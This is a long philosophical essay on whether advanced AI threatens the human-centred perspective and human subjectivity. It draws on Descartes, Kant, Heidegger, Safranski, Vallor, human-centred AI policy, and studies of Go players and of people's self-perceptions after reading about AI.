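# Whether advanced AI threatens the human-centred perspective and human subjectivity

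## What is said to be at risk

A human-centred perspective puts human beings first, whether in ability, in moral importance or as the judges of what matters. Human subjectivity means being someone who has experiences, holds a view of herself, makes up her own mind and is recognised by others as a person. Some philosophers, churches and policymakers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could damage both without killing anyone or making anyone poorer. This worry is distinct from the better-known one about catastrophe, and some who hold it think the talk of catastrophe is a distraction.

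The worry that AI threatens human subjectivity is easiest to see in a case where nothing goes wrong. Suppose the residents of a town let AI systems write their letters, settle their disputes and choose their careers, and the systems do it well. Letters get kinder replies than they used to. Two neighbours who had fought for years over a hedge get a ruling in an afternoon that both think is fair. A school-leaver who would have ended up working in her uncle's garage trains as a veterinary nurse and loves the work. Nobody has lied to the residents or forced them, and they can stop at any time. Ten years later, a woman asks her brother why he forgave her for selling their mother's house. He can't tell her, because an AI wrote the letter forgiving her and he approved it without thinking about it.

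The town may have lost only some chores. People have always used scribes, matchmakers and magistrates, and a man who pays a solicitor to write to the council has not given up part of his humanity.

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued in *AI Is an Existential Threat* (Scientific American, 2023) that people are creatures who make judgements. The fewer they make, he wrote, the worse they are likely to become at making them. He described two smaller losses as well: chance discoveries, which recommendation engines replace with planned suggestions, and the student essay as a way of teaching people to think. He thought humanity would survive these losses but live a poorer life. He offered no measurements, so his claim that disuse weakens judgement is a prediction. He also thought fears of catastrophe were overblown, partly because of the limits of AI systems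 in 2023. That reason is much weaker now, but his worry about judgement does not depend on it.

Eisikovits describes a loss of capacity, and the brother's letter points to another kind of loss. Levine, in *The worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial*, quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that people find meaning only because they can talk with one another and make sense to one another and to themselves. The brother's letter was fine as a letter, but it wasn't him making sense to his sister. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest describes something similar in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), where she writes of people who "abandon our voice, forget how to use it". For others, the whole problem is that machines have become cleverer than people, but none of these writers makes that complaint here. So it helps to have separate names for the things different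 people think are being lost.

### Three senses and four parts

"Human-centred perspective" has three senses. *Rank* is the belief that humans stand above all other beings in some capacity, usually intelligence. A teacher who tells her class that people are the cleverest things on Earth is asserting rank. *Priority* is the belief that human interests count for more than the comparable interests of other beings. Someone who would rescue a stranger from a fire before a dog, while granting that the dog wants to live just as much, is acting on priority. *Standpoint* is the fact, or the claim, that humans judge what matters from within human life and its concerns. Parish councillors who weigh a new road by its noise, the journey times and the view from the churchyard are judging from a human standpoint, however much they value animals.

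Human subjectivity has four parts. *Experience* is what it is like to live through something, such as how a toothache feels. *Self-understanding* is the picture people have of what they are, as when a widow still thinks of herself as a wife. *Judgement* is forming beliefs and choosing goals for reasons one has weighed oneself, as a juror does when she thinks over the evidence and changes her mind. *Standing* is recognition by others as a person who is owed reasons and respect. A bank clerk gives an applicant standing by explaining a refusal instead of just sending him away.

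The philosopher Fiorella Battaglia (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*. Battaglia separates claims of human supremacy from the first-person perspective, meaning an agent's own experience and self-understanding, and from the second-person perspective, in which agents recognise one another.

Someone can believe in human rank without believing in human priority, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. A chess player gives up rank but keeps priority if she concedes that her phone can beat her, and that software will soon outdo her at everything else, but still holds that her daughter's pain counts for more than a pig's. Someone who thinks humans are the cleverest animals but counts a pig's pain as heavily as an equal human pain accepts rank without priority.

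The human standpoint is harder to separate from the other concerns. People may be unable to lose it entirely, since everyone judges from some standpoint and humans judge from within a human life. But they can stop doing the judging. A system could put human welfare ahead of everything else yet measure it by a quantity that no human would recognise as welfare, and the public might accept the measure because the system had been right before. Human interests would still come first, but nobody would be deciding from within a human life what those interests are.

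Standing is the part of subjectivity that can most clearly be lost without the others. Enslaved people went on feeling, judging and knowing who they were while the law treated them as property, although what they lost was recognition of their standing, not their claim to it. Self-understanding can also change by itself. A man who comes to think of himself as a slow computer still feels his toothache and decides how to vote, and his friends still apologise when they wrong him. Experience is harder to separate. An anaesthetic removes it for an hour and leaves the patient's standing intact, but it also suspends her judgement. Removing experience alone requires a thought experiment, the philosophers' "zombie", which behaves just like a person but feels nothing, and many philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent.

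The claim that human interests come first is separable from the claim that humans are the most intelligent. But anyone who bases the first claim on the second would have to give up both if AI became more intelligent than humans.

The town has kept much of what is on this list. Its people feel as much as they ever did, and the systems work for their benefit. Their judgement has weakened, though not equally. A resident of fifty who weighed the matter and handed over her correspondence used her judgement in doing so, much as she would in hiring the solicitor. Her grandson, who has never composed a difficult letter or lost an argument about a hedge, never had that judgement to hand over. It is less clear whether people have kept their standing. The two neighbours got a fair ruling, but neither had to give the other a reason, and giving each other reasons is a large part of how people recognise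 one another as persons.

### The thinking subject and the self-legislating person

The idea that each human being is a subject, and that this is the important thing about them, has a history in European philosophy, and two episodes in that history are relevant here.

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes set out to doubt everything he could. He imagined that a powerful deceiver had fooled him about the sky, the earth and his own body. The one belief that survived was that he existed, since he had to exist to be fooled. When he asked what he was, he passed over the traditional answer, "a rational animal", because it would only raise harder questions about "rational" and "animal". He decided that he was a thinking thing, which he described as one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, refuses, imagines and perceives. Even if he was only dreaming of light and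 heat, he was certain that he *seemed* to see and feel them.

That list includes experience and judgement but not standing, since Descartes's subject is sure of itself before it is sure that anybody else exists. A few pages later, Descartes looks out of a window at people in the street and observes that he sees only hats and cloaks, which might cover machines worked by springs. He judges that there are men underneath. This is an early statement of the problem of telling persons from mechanisms. The same pages also hint at humans' rank above other animals. Descartes suggests that any animal might perceive a piece of wax by its senses, but that it takes a human mind to grasp what the wax is, apart from its changing smell and shape.

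Immanuel Kant shifted the emphasis from knowing to acting. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he complained that earlier moralists had seen that duty binds people to laws but had missed where the laws come from. He held that each person is subject only to laws that he gives himself and that could also hold for everyone, and he called this autonomy. Kant's sense is stricter than the ordinary one, which means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons and doesn't require asking whether everyone could follow them.

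Kant concluded from this that a being that can legislate for itself is an end in itself, and that nobody may use it merely as a means. Guyer (2004), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, reads him as making human freedom the ultimate source of value, expressed between people in the possibility of consenting, or refusing to consent, to what others do. In the ideal case, all agents pursue ends they have freely chosen, as far as everyone else's equal freedom allows. This view connects judgement with standing, in that we owe people reasons because they are able to weigh them.

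*Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds the most defensible core of Kant's argument in the claim that anyone who takes up a practical point of view, by asking "what should I do?", already presupposes that her will is autonomous. The entry concedes that this is unlikely to persuade a true sceptic. On this view, a resident of the town who opens the message about her career and does what it recommends may hardly have taken up the practical point of view at all. Kant's argument also rests on rational nature, of which human beings are the instance we know, so it supports the standing of persons without giving the human species any special rank.

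Something like this picture passed into human rights. The first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) describes all human beings as free and equal in dignity and rights, and endowed with reason and conscience. Its drafters came from several religious and philosophical traditions and agreed on the wording more readily than on the grounds for it, so the article is not simply Kant in legal form, though its structure is recognisably similar. As Battaglia puts it, human rights depend on a concept of humans as moral subjects. The European Union later wrote its own list of such rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, through which these ideas reached AI law.

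### "Human-centred AI"

Most people today who come across the word "human-centred" in connection with AI find it in a design or policy phrase. The phrase often refers to something narrower than the outlook described above, even though it sounds like a reference to that outlook.

The usual reference in design is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Engineers had long used a ten-step scale, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, that runs from full human control to full computer autonomy, so more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaced this scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and told designers to aim high on both. A rough example is a camera that sets its own focus and exposure but lets the photographer choose the picture and overrule any setting. *Human-Centered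 Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement, adds that designers can fail by combining too much automation with too little control, or too much control with too little automation.

In policy, the phrase has legal weight. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* says that the Council adopted the EU's AI Act on 21 May 2024 and that the Act entered into force that August. *Article 1*, as published by the European Commission, lists among the Act's purposes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the Charter. The Act comes closest to explaining "human-centric" in *Recital 6* of its preamble, reprinted by the data-protection firm DATUREX, which describes AI as "a tool for people" with human well-being as the ultimate aim. A 2019 EU document quoted by Guest gives a fuller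 definition, which bases the approach on respect for human dignity and gives the human being "a unique and inalienable moral status". This definition includes both the idea that humans have moral standing, in "inalienable", and a suggestion that they have priority, in "unique".

The town would pass most of these tests. Its systems are tools for people and they raise well-being. On Shneiderman's chart they score high for automation and arguably for control as well, since any resident can rewrite any letter, though the residents don't. Giving people a control doesn't guarantee that they will keep exercising judgement with it, which was Eisikovits's worry.

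People who use the label also disagree about what it means. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, collected 81 definitions and extracted 78 attributes from them. He cut these to 26 and asked 120 AI professionals and domain experts to rate the importance of each on a seven-point scale. "Human values" had the highest mean rating, at 5.91, followed by "human dignity" at 5.42 and "human control" at 5.38. Ratings of "human control" were among the more varied. I wouldn't put much weight on the order of these three, since only about half a point separates them. Respondents seem to have been reluctant to rate any attribute with "human" in its name as unimportant.

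In the most searching criticism of the phrase, Guest finds four themes in it: supporting human skills without displacing them, building human values such as transparency into systems, treating human performance as the benchmark for machines, and studying machines with the methods psychologists use on people. She calls the themes related and describes IBM's version of the idea as "different but not entirely incompatible" with the academic ones, though other critics sometimes call the meanings incompatible. The first and third themes are still in strong tension, because a laboratory that aims for human-level performance at professional work is building something that could displace the skills it has promised to support.

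Her own proposal is that all AI is already human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour, which includes the abacus and the alarm clock, and she insists that there are always people behind the artefact, from programmers to badly paid data workers. The useful question is then how the relationship affects the people in it. It may enhance their thinking, as an abacus does by training mental arithmetic. It may replace some labour without changing their skills, as a calculator does for an adult who can already add. Or it may displace a skill, as a calculator does for a child who never learns to add.

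That last pair describes the grandmother and the grandson in the town rather well. It also casts doubt on Guest's view that current language models, image generators and chatbots always count as displacement. If the same calculator can be harmless to an adult and harmful to a child, the effect of a language model should also depend on its user.

Other critics question how the word "human" is used. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that prominent writing on the subject appeals to the human without examining the idea, and tends to picture a universal, individual and exceptional being. It proposes instead Arendt's view of human life as essentially political, something people do together. Battaglia points out that "human-centred" is praise in AI ethics, while in environmental ethics it is usually a criticism of the attitude that wrecked the landscape. Someone can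 want people to have control over their own actions while doubting that humans have a privileged moral status, and she thinks the European approach invites confusion by failing to separate the two.

Two questions remain about the town and the places starting to resemble it. The first is which of these things, if any, people are losing to AI. The second is whether the loss would be bad, since someone could accept everything said about the brother's letter and still think that the residents had gained more than they lost.

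## Losing first place in intelligence

For centuries, educated Europeans placed human beings on a ladder called the great chain of being, with God and the angels at the top, then humans, animals, plants and minerals. Aristotle had supplied much of the biology. Animals ranked above plants because they could move about, and humans ranked above animals because they could reason. A machine that reasons better than humans has no obvious place on this ladder except above them.

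### Three blows and a fourth

In a 1917 essay, Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, described three blows that scientists had struck against humanity's self-love. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. Darwin had shown that humans and apes share ancestors. The third blow was Freud's own discovery that the ego "is not master in its own house", because unconscious forces guide much of what people think and do. Freud called each blow a *Kränkung*, a word that a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint places somewhere between a blow, an affront and a humiliation.

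Freud's list is more convincing as psychology than as history. Arthur Lovejoy, who wrote the standard history of the great chain of being, pointed out that the centre of the medieval universe was its lowest point, the furthest from heaven. Moving the Earth away from the centre could as easily have seemed to raise humanity's status.

The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds AI to the list of blows to human pride in *Die vierte Kränkung* (roughly "The Fourth Blow", 2026). He argues that after Darwin and Freud, people could still tell themselves that they were the cleverest beings. Now machines made of dead matter will outdo them at many kinds of thinking, perhaps all, and the blow is worse because people built the machines themselves.

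Others had filled the fourth place before him, including the historian Bruce Mazlish, who assigned it to machines in 1967, when no computer could beat a good chess player. More recently, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called AI a fourth "decentering" of humanity. They think it differs from the others because people had to study to grasp the significance of Copernicus's work, whereas anyone with a phone encounters AI through predictive text and automatic translation.

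Another difference matters more for the argument. Copernicus and Darwin corrected mistakes, since the Earth was never at the centre and humans had always been related to apes. But humans really were the most intelligent creatures they knew of, and if that stops being true, it is because people have changed the world. Safranski therefore has to identify a different mistake, which he finds in the belief that intelligence made humans special. In his view, *Geist*, usually translated as "spirit" or "mind", makes them special.

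### The argument from superior intelligence

The worry rests on two premises. The first is that human worth, or the meaning of human life, depends on humans being more intelligent than anything else on Earth. The second is that machines are overtaking humans in intelligence. If both are true, AI undermines human worth or empties human life of meaning. Safranski largely accepts the premise about machines and rejects the one about humans.

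The evidence about machines is clearest in games. In the board game Go, the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate their odds of winning. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has ever had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, reached 5,185. On the usual formula, a gap of 1,285 points gives the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(1285/400)), or about one win in 1,600 games. This is only a rough estimate, because humans would lose every match against the program, so its rating has to come from games against other programs.

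The list of things machines can do beyond playing games has grown quickly. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), listed board games, translation, driverless cars, medical diagnosis and image recognition, and noted that AI had begun to write poems and music. Four years later, Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, could add designing drugs, negotiating deals and writing wedding vows. Pointing to what machines can't do yet is an unreliable way to defend human rank, because such lists quickly go out of date.

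None of this quite establishes that machines are more intelligent than people. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Cambria and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI, describe strong performance on tasks under specified conditions but decline to claim broad "cognitive superiority" for it. If a system drafts better contracts than solicitors do, whether it is more intelligent than they are still depends on what else one counts, and on whether intelligence is a single quantity. But the argument doesn't need machines to outperform people at everything. If human worth rested on being the most intelligent, being outperformed at most things would be enough to threaten it.

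Losing first place in intelligence would threaten human worth only if that worth depended on being the most intelligent, and infants show that it doesn't. A newborn can't follow an argument, and a crow would beat her at most puzzles, but no one thinks her life is worth less than the crow's. Her future intelligence doesn't explain this, because some people have severe cognitive disabilities that they will never lose, and their parents don't think of them as worth less either. Someone might say instead that they belong to a species whose members are usually intelligent. That makes worth depend on membership, and it still fails if the species must be the most intelligent kind of thing there is, because every human would then lose their worth once machines became more intelligent.

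Human worth may depend on having a certain sort of mind, which a person keeps even when something with a better mind appears. Kant's argument about autonomy, for example, requires people to be able to reason about what to do, regardless of whether anyone else can reason better. Many defenders of human dignity go further and deny that worth depends on ability at all.

The ladder gives little support to the idea that humans must come first, since medieval Christians placed angels above them. Thomas Aquinas taught that angels understand at once what humans have to work out step by step, yet he did not conclude that human life was worthless. His example shows that people can accept the existence of far better minds and still value their own lives, though his confidence came from a faith in God that not everyone shares.

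People have also used rankings of intelligence against one another. Men have claimed that women reason less well, colonists have claimed the same of the peoples they ruled, and both have used the claim to justify giving orders. People who have been ranked low may not much regret the loss of such rankings.

### Go after AlphaGo

The argument is stronger when it is about meaning, because some people do build their lives on being the best. Lee Sedol of South Korea was one of the strongest Go players in history. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* quotes a remark he made a few years before he faced a computer, in which he granted that the West had chess but called Go "an incomparably more subtle and intelligent game". In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat him by four games to one. He retired in 2019, telling the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world,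 there was something he could not beat. Being first seems to have been a large part of what made the game worth playing professionally for Lee.

Most players kept playing. *Opening strategies in the game of go* describes the programs as good for the game, because Lee's defeat brought Go to public attention and players gained excellent teaching tools. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human moves had been fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the same kind of technology came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off two percentage points higher than before. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

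The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since players might have been getting better for other reasons. But Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment in players who were serving in the Korean Army and had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

In another study, Shin and colleagues (2023) looked at human games played between 2018 and 2021 and found better moves and many more new openings, with novelty and quality now going together. However, the players may have copied many of these moves from AI. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how researchers replayed three hundred years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would have chosen the same move. Agreement had been growing over the centuries, and it rose steeply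 after 2017. A move that is new to the record of human games can therefore still have come from a machine. Human play did improve, but this is weaker evidence that AI freed players to invent than it first appears.

These results bear on Han's answer to the loss of rank. Han, who teaches philosophy at Peking University, grants that AlphaGo Zero challenged the idea that human intellect is unique, since it taught itself Go from little more than the rules. He also grants that if machines become agents with general intelligence, humans will be only one kind of rational being among several. But people made AI to do what their own minds are too slow for, and he argues that making it raises their own intellect too. He imagines the earliest humans refusing to cook food or build houses because it would change what they were. In his view, people who want to keep human nature as it is today are making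 the same mistake. He complains that the pessimists picture AI improving without limit while the people who improve it stay the same. If people had stopped developing, he says, AI would never advance beyond its present level and so would not be a threat.

That last step is less convincing now because it assumes that AI can improve only if people do. The columnist in Mint already describes AI as able to keep improving itself. Even if that understates how much people still contribute, AI's progress is now less closely tied to human progress. Han also conflates what people can do with their tools and what they can do unaided. Cranes let humanity lift more, but they don't make crane drivers stronger.

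The example of Go supports Han's view better than his own argument does. A professional playing without a computer is now better than she would have been in 2016, so her own intellect has improved. In Guest's terms, the program has enhanced her thinking, as an abacus does. But she didn't build the program. She improved by learning from it, and she is still more than a thousand rating points behind it. Machines can therefore raise human ability without returning humans to first place.

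The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Enormous numbers of people still play chess and argue about who the greatest champion was. They want to see what human players can do, just as crowds watch foot races although a bicycle is faster.

Not everyone will necessarily feel this way about work. Chess players care about playing at least as much as the result, and a rule forbids computer help during their games, but translators have no such rule. A mathematician who has spent six years on a proof mainly wants to know whether the theorem is true, so if a machine settles the question, those years lose some of their point. The novelist Arundhati Roy, quoted in Mint, worries that future generations won't know the "impossible pain and ecstatic pleasure" of solving an equation for themselves. They still could, even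 if machines were better at it, but they would need a reason to.

### From intelligence to spirit

After AlphaGo's victories, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the wins seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. They wondered whether people were redefining what it means to be human in order to stay different from machines.

As Simmons describes, the researchers listed twenty attributes. Ten were things that AI also does, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive of humans, and included having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but only narrowly on the ten that AI shares. Then about 800 other people read an article, half of them about the "artificial intelligence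 revolution" and the rest about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect". In one of the further experiments, telling people that AI was improving produced the same result. Santoro and Monin report nearly 5,000 participants across four experiments. They had also expected people to play down the attributes that AI shares, but people who read about AI thought love more essential to being human without thinking logic any less so. This is a milder change than replacing one standard of humanness with another. The participants gave their ratings just after reading or hearing about AI, so the results reveal little about how long the change lasts. They also took part in the months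 before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

Two later studies are relevant, though neither repeats the experiment. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about the ability to act and to feel, before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards people rated their own abilities more highly but thought both less unique to humans. This need not contradict the AI effect, although it sounds like the opposite, because the questions were different. Someone can think that love is essential to being human and also suspect that a machine might be capable of it.

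Pan, Xu and Ward (2025), in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, these adolescents gave humans an average of 8.7 for the capacity to feel and AI 2.7. For the capacity to plan and act on purpose, the averages were 8.4 and 4.6. The gaps were smaller among heavier users of AI, by about 0.8 points for feeling and 0.6 for planning with each step up a five-point scale of use. Heavier users rated AI more highly than light users did but rated humans about the same, so they don't seem to have thought less of people. The survey can't show whether using AI changed anyone's views. Its measure of use is also very broad and includes unlocking a phone with one's face.

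Safranski's list of what AI lacks closely resembles the attributes in Santoro and Monin's questionnaire. According to Watson's Swiss review of the book, *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* (roughly, "How we humanise AI and devalue ourselves in the process"), the list includes feelings, care, empathy, morality, a body, an unconscious, a will and a creative imagination. After reading about AI, Safranski came to rate distinctively human attributes more highly, as the participants did. His conclusion is therefore predictable, but it could still be right. People thought love more important than cleverness long before there were computers, as when St Paul told the Corinthians that if he understood all mysteries but had no love, he was nothing.

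Still, people have often picked the next special trait because no machine had it yet. Lee's remark about Go and chess looks like a small example, since it placed the subtler intelligence in Go after computers had already mastered chess. Others have stopped claiming logic as the special trait and claimed intuition instead, which now looks like a poor choice. Cambria and colleagues ask the reader to choose between two absurd claims, either that all cats are male and all dogs are female, or the reverse. Logic can't decide between them, yet most men in Western culture find it obvious that the dogs should be the males. Intuition of this kind works by similarity and association, and Cambria and colleagues argue that neural networks, the basis of current AI, do this well.

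Creativity is another ability that people have seen as distinctly human, and they tend to defend that view. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. The bias was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was the same, its appearance can't explain the difference. The label may still give people a fair reason to care less, since a picture can matter partly because somebody made it, but that doesn't explain why the picture should seem less creative.

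Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Social Referent*, found that people who believed AI had made the jokes, stories, poems or pictures they saw became more confident in their own creative abilities than people who believed another person had made them. One might expect people to lose confidence in their own work if AI were wounding their pride, so this finding suggests that AI has not yet hurt human pride much, at least in the arts.

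Safranski's list is flawed because it mixes different kinds of thing. Creative imagination shows in what someone makes, so a machine can challenge people's monopoly on it by making something as good. Fear and pleasure are experiences, and a machine might produce every outward sign of them and feel nothing, so its behaviour couldn't settle whether it has them. Safranski's claim is therefore safer for fear and pleasure, but also harder to check. The columnist in Mint objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, when scientists are only beginning to understand consciousness. Safranski also reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT's answer is that it cannot suffer, marvel or die. This is weak support, because on his own account such systems play back patterns that people have made.

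Foxes also have fear, pleasure, drives and a body, so these don't distinguish humans from other animals. The great chain of being placed people above the beasts because people could reason. Monin told Simmons that people who compared themselves with animals used to single out language, logic and reason. Now that the contrast is with machines, people point to feelings, many of which they share with animals. Humans may still be the only things with both reason and feelings, but then they are special only for the combination, and only as long as no machine acquires feelings too.

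Safranski is probably right if he means that love and suffering matter more to a human life than skill at chess, and this would be true even if machines could love. But if he means that they matter because only humans have them, he is still defending humans' superior rank and has only changed the standard for it.

Safranski also describes a hurt that has little to do with rank. In *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, he told the Austrian newspaper Krone that he was happy to leave mathematics and chess to the machines. He said it hurts to notice how mechanical parts of our own mental life are, and he compared some of it to a machine for threshing out phrases. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a wedding speech and it produces, nearly word for word, the speech he was proud of giving at his brother's wedding. He may wonder how much of what he says is just as mechanical, even though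 the machine hasn't beaten him at anything.

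## Judging human beings by the standards of machines

The man with the wedding speech has begun to describe himself in words made for machines. The habit is old and mostly harmless. People say they need time to process bad news, or that they are running on empty. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) mentions holidays that people take to "recharge our batteries" so that they can be more productive when they get back. People who say this are speaking figuratively, but they are still giving work as the reason for their holiday.

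Some philosophers fear that AI will lead people from describing themselves as machines to judging their own worth by the standards of machines. This would harm their self-understanding. A woman could keep her job, her friends and her feelings, and still come to think of herself as a slow processor of information.

### Heidegger and the call centre

Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* gives a famous account of how this might happen. The essay appeared in 1954, two years before a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. It is notoriously hard to read, but its main argument has only a few steps.

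Heidegger distinguishes technology from what he calls its essence, and is less concerned with machines than with a way of seeing things that comes with them. People always encounter a thing *as* something, so a river can be a border, a place to swim or the home of a god. Heidegger calls this "revealing". In the modern age, he thinks, things increasingly appear as supplies to store and draw on at will. To the operators of a hydroelectric plant, the Rhine is a source of water pressure. He calls such supplies "standing-reserve" and this way of seeing "enframing", which he insists is "nothing technological, nothing on the order of a machine".

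People become part of the reserve too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. Seeing everything as a supply crowds out other ways of seeing. Heidegger adds that people fail to notice that this is a way of seeing, so they take it for the plain truth about what exists.

Suppose a woman answers the phone for a water company. Software records how long each call lasts, whether the customer rings back and how he rates her, and combines these into a score out of 100. Her manager has sixty staff in another city and knows them only by their scores. One morning an old man rings to take his wife's name off the bill, because she died on Sunday. The woman stays on the line for nineteen minutes while he talks about his wife. That afternoon the manager sees that her score has fallen from 78 to 74. He would have been proud of her if he had heard the call, but he has only the score, which he uses to work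 out how many staff he needs on Monday. For his purposes she is standing-reserve. After a year of this she hears a shaky voice and thinks "long one", and at home she tells her husband that she's a 74. By then she sees herself as the manager sees her, and has stopped noticing that there are other ways to see herself.

None of this requires AI, since factory managers were timing workers with stopwatches before the First World War. But AI can let a score cover more. If software can rate a voice for warmth, the company might give the woman full marks for her nineteen minutes. That would be fairer to her, but it would also turn her kindness into one more resource and give her a reason to be kind to widowers that has nothing to do with them.

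Heidegger's account is too sweeping, however. Plunkett (2024) notes its totalising character, since Heidegger claims that modern technology prevents people from understanding nature as anything but a resource, "a gigantic gasoline station". But people switch between ways of seeing throughout the day, and the manager doesn't see their own children as a resource. Heidegger also calls this ordering of the world "no merely human doing", which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, although somebody at the water company chose the formula and a union might get it changed. In the 1949 lecture that he later expanded into the essay, Heidegger, who had been a member of the Nazi party, said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that allows such different things to be treated as essentially the same may describe the woman's score well,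 but it doesn't help anyone decide how bad the score is.

### Shrinking the human to fit the test

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) makes a related complaint about the word "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of current AI, why he kept warning about "superhuman" AI when the systems had no empathy, no moral intelligence and no capacity to reflect on themselves. She asked how something could become more than human merely by solving problems faster. Bengio replied by asking whether she didn't think her own brain was a machine.

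Her argument comes down to five premises.

1. People who call AI "superhuman" mean that it outperforms humans at a wide range of tasks.
2. "Superhuman" means human and more, as with Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flying.
3. Anyone who uses the word for something that only performs tasks therefore implies that being human consists in performing tasks.
4. Being human includes feeling, caring and reflecting on oneself, and AI does none of these.
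5. People who absorb the smaller picture come to think less of themselves and one another, because machines do the tasks better.

If all five are true, the talk of superhuman AI first shrinks what "human" means and then finds humans wanting.

The evidence for premise 1, about what people mean by the word, is good. Bengio speaks of a "vast array of tasks". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is narrower still, since a man who spends his days looking after two toddlers and his mother does hardly any of the work that economists count. But OpenAI was defining something it hoped to build with a billion dollars from Microsoft, not a person, and it needed some way to tell whether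 it had succeeded.

Premise 2 holds for Superman but not for much ordinary speech. Vallor points out that nobody talks about superhuman cheetahs, although cheetahs outrun every human. Yet people do credit bloodhounds with a superhuman sense of smell, and researchers call Go programs superhuman without thinking of Go players as mere producers of moves. In those cases the speaker names the ability. When speakers say only "superhuman AI", listeners have to guess which abilities are meant, and some will assume all of them.

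The same distinction helps with premise 3, the claim about what the word implies, and with benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI systems, often beside a human score. A score on one scale implies nothing about what the scale leaves out. Weighing a baby and a bag of potatoes in the same units doesn't imply that they are alike in other ways. Similarly, a benchmark comparison needn't imply that people are task-performers, but it starts to when people treat the tests as complete. The philosopher Sasha Mudd, in Prospect, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that put the chance of machines outperforming humans "in every possible task" by 2047 at 50 per cent. Someone who reads "every possible task" as "everything people do" has taken the step that Vallor warns about. That reading overlooks things people do, such as sitting with a dying father, that aren't jobs a better performer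 could take over.

Vallor is sure of premise 4, writing that "An AI tool is dark inside." Others are less sure, and a system that did have feelings would have a better claim to being called superhuman. Her complaint stands despite this doubt, because the people who call a system superhuman don't first check whether it feels anything. She also wrote that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. If that is a claim about tasks, it has become much less plausible since 2024, and the argument is stronger without it.

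Premise 5, that the talk does harm, is the hardest to establish. Vallor argues from history that throughout the industrial age, those who profited from human labour encouraged people to see themselves as inefficient and replaceable machines, and that labour and human rights movements fought back with standards such as dignity and justice. She has no measurements, and the "AI effect" that Santoro and Monin found suggests the opposite, since people who had read about AI rated love and morality as more essential to being human. Vallor herself hopes for something like this, and recalls the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 about people rediscovering the pleasure of cooking after the microwave had nearly replaced it. But how other people see a person matters too. The woman at the water company could value her own warmth more than ever and still work for someone who thinks of her as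 a 74.

### People as projects

Catholic writers use the word "technocratic" for an outlook that treats everything as material to control and improve. Pope Francis criticised this outlook in *Laudato si'* (2015), mainly in relation to the natural world. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026) argues that AI amplifies the outlook, and that people who adopt it see themselves as projects to be optimised.

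Much of this does not depend on theology. Anyone can ask whether AI tools lead people to score their own sleep, moods and conversations, and whether this makes them happier. Some things also go wrong when people pursue them as self-improvement. A man who rings his sister every Sunday because an app recommends social contact for his blood pressure is doing something odd, even if his blood pressure falls. Self-improvement also requires a standard, and if he takes his from the app, somebody at the company that makes it has decided what would count as a better version of him.

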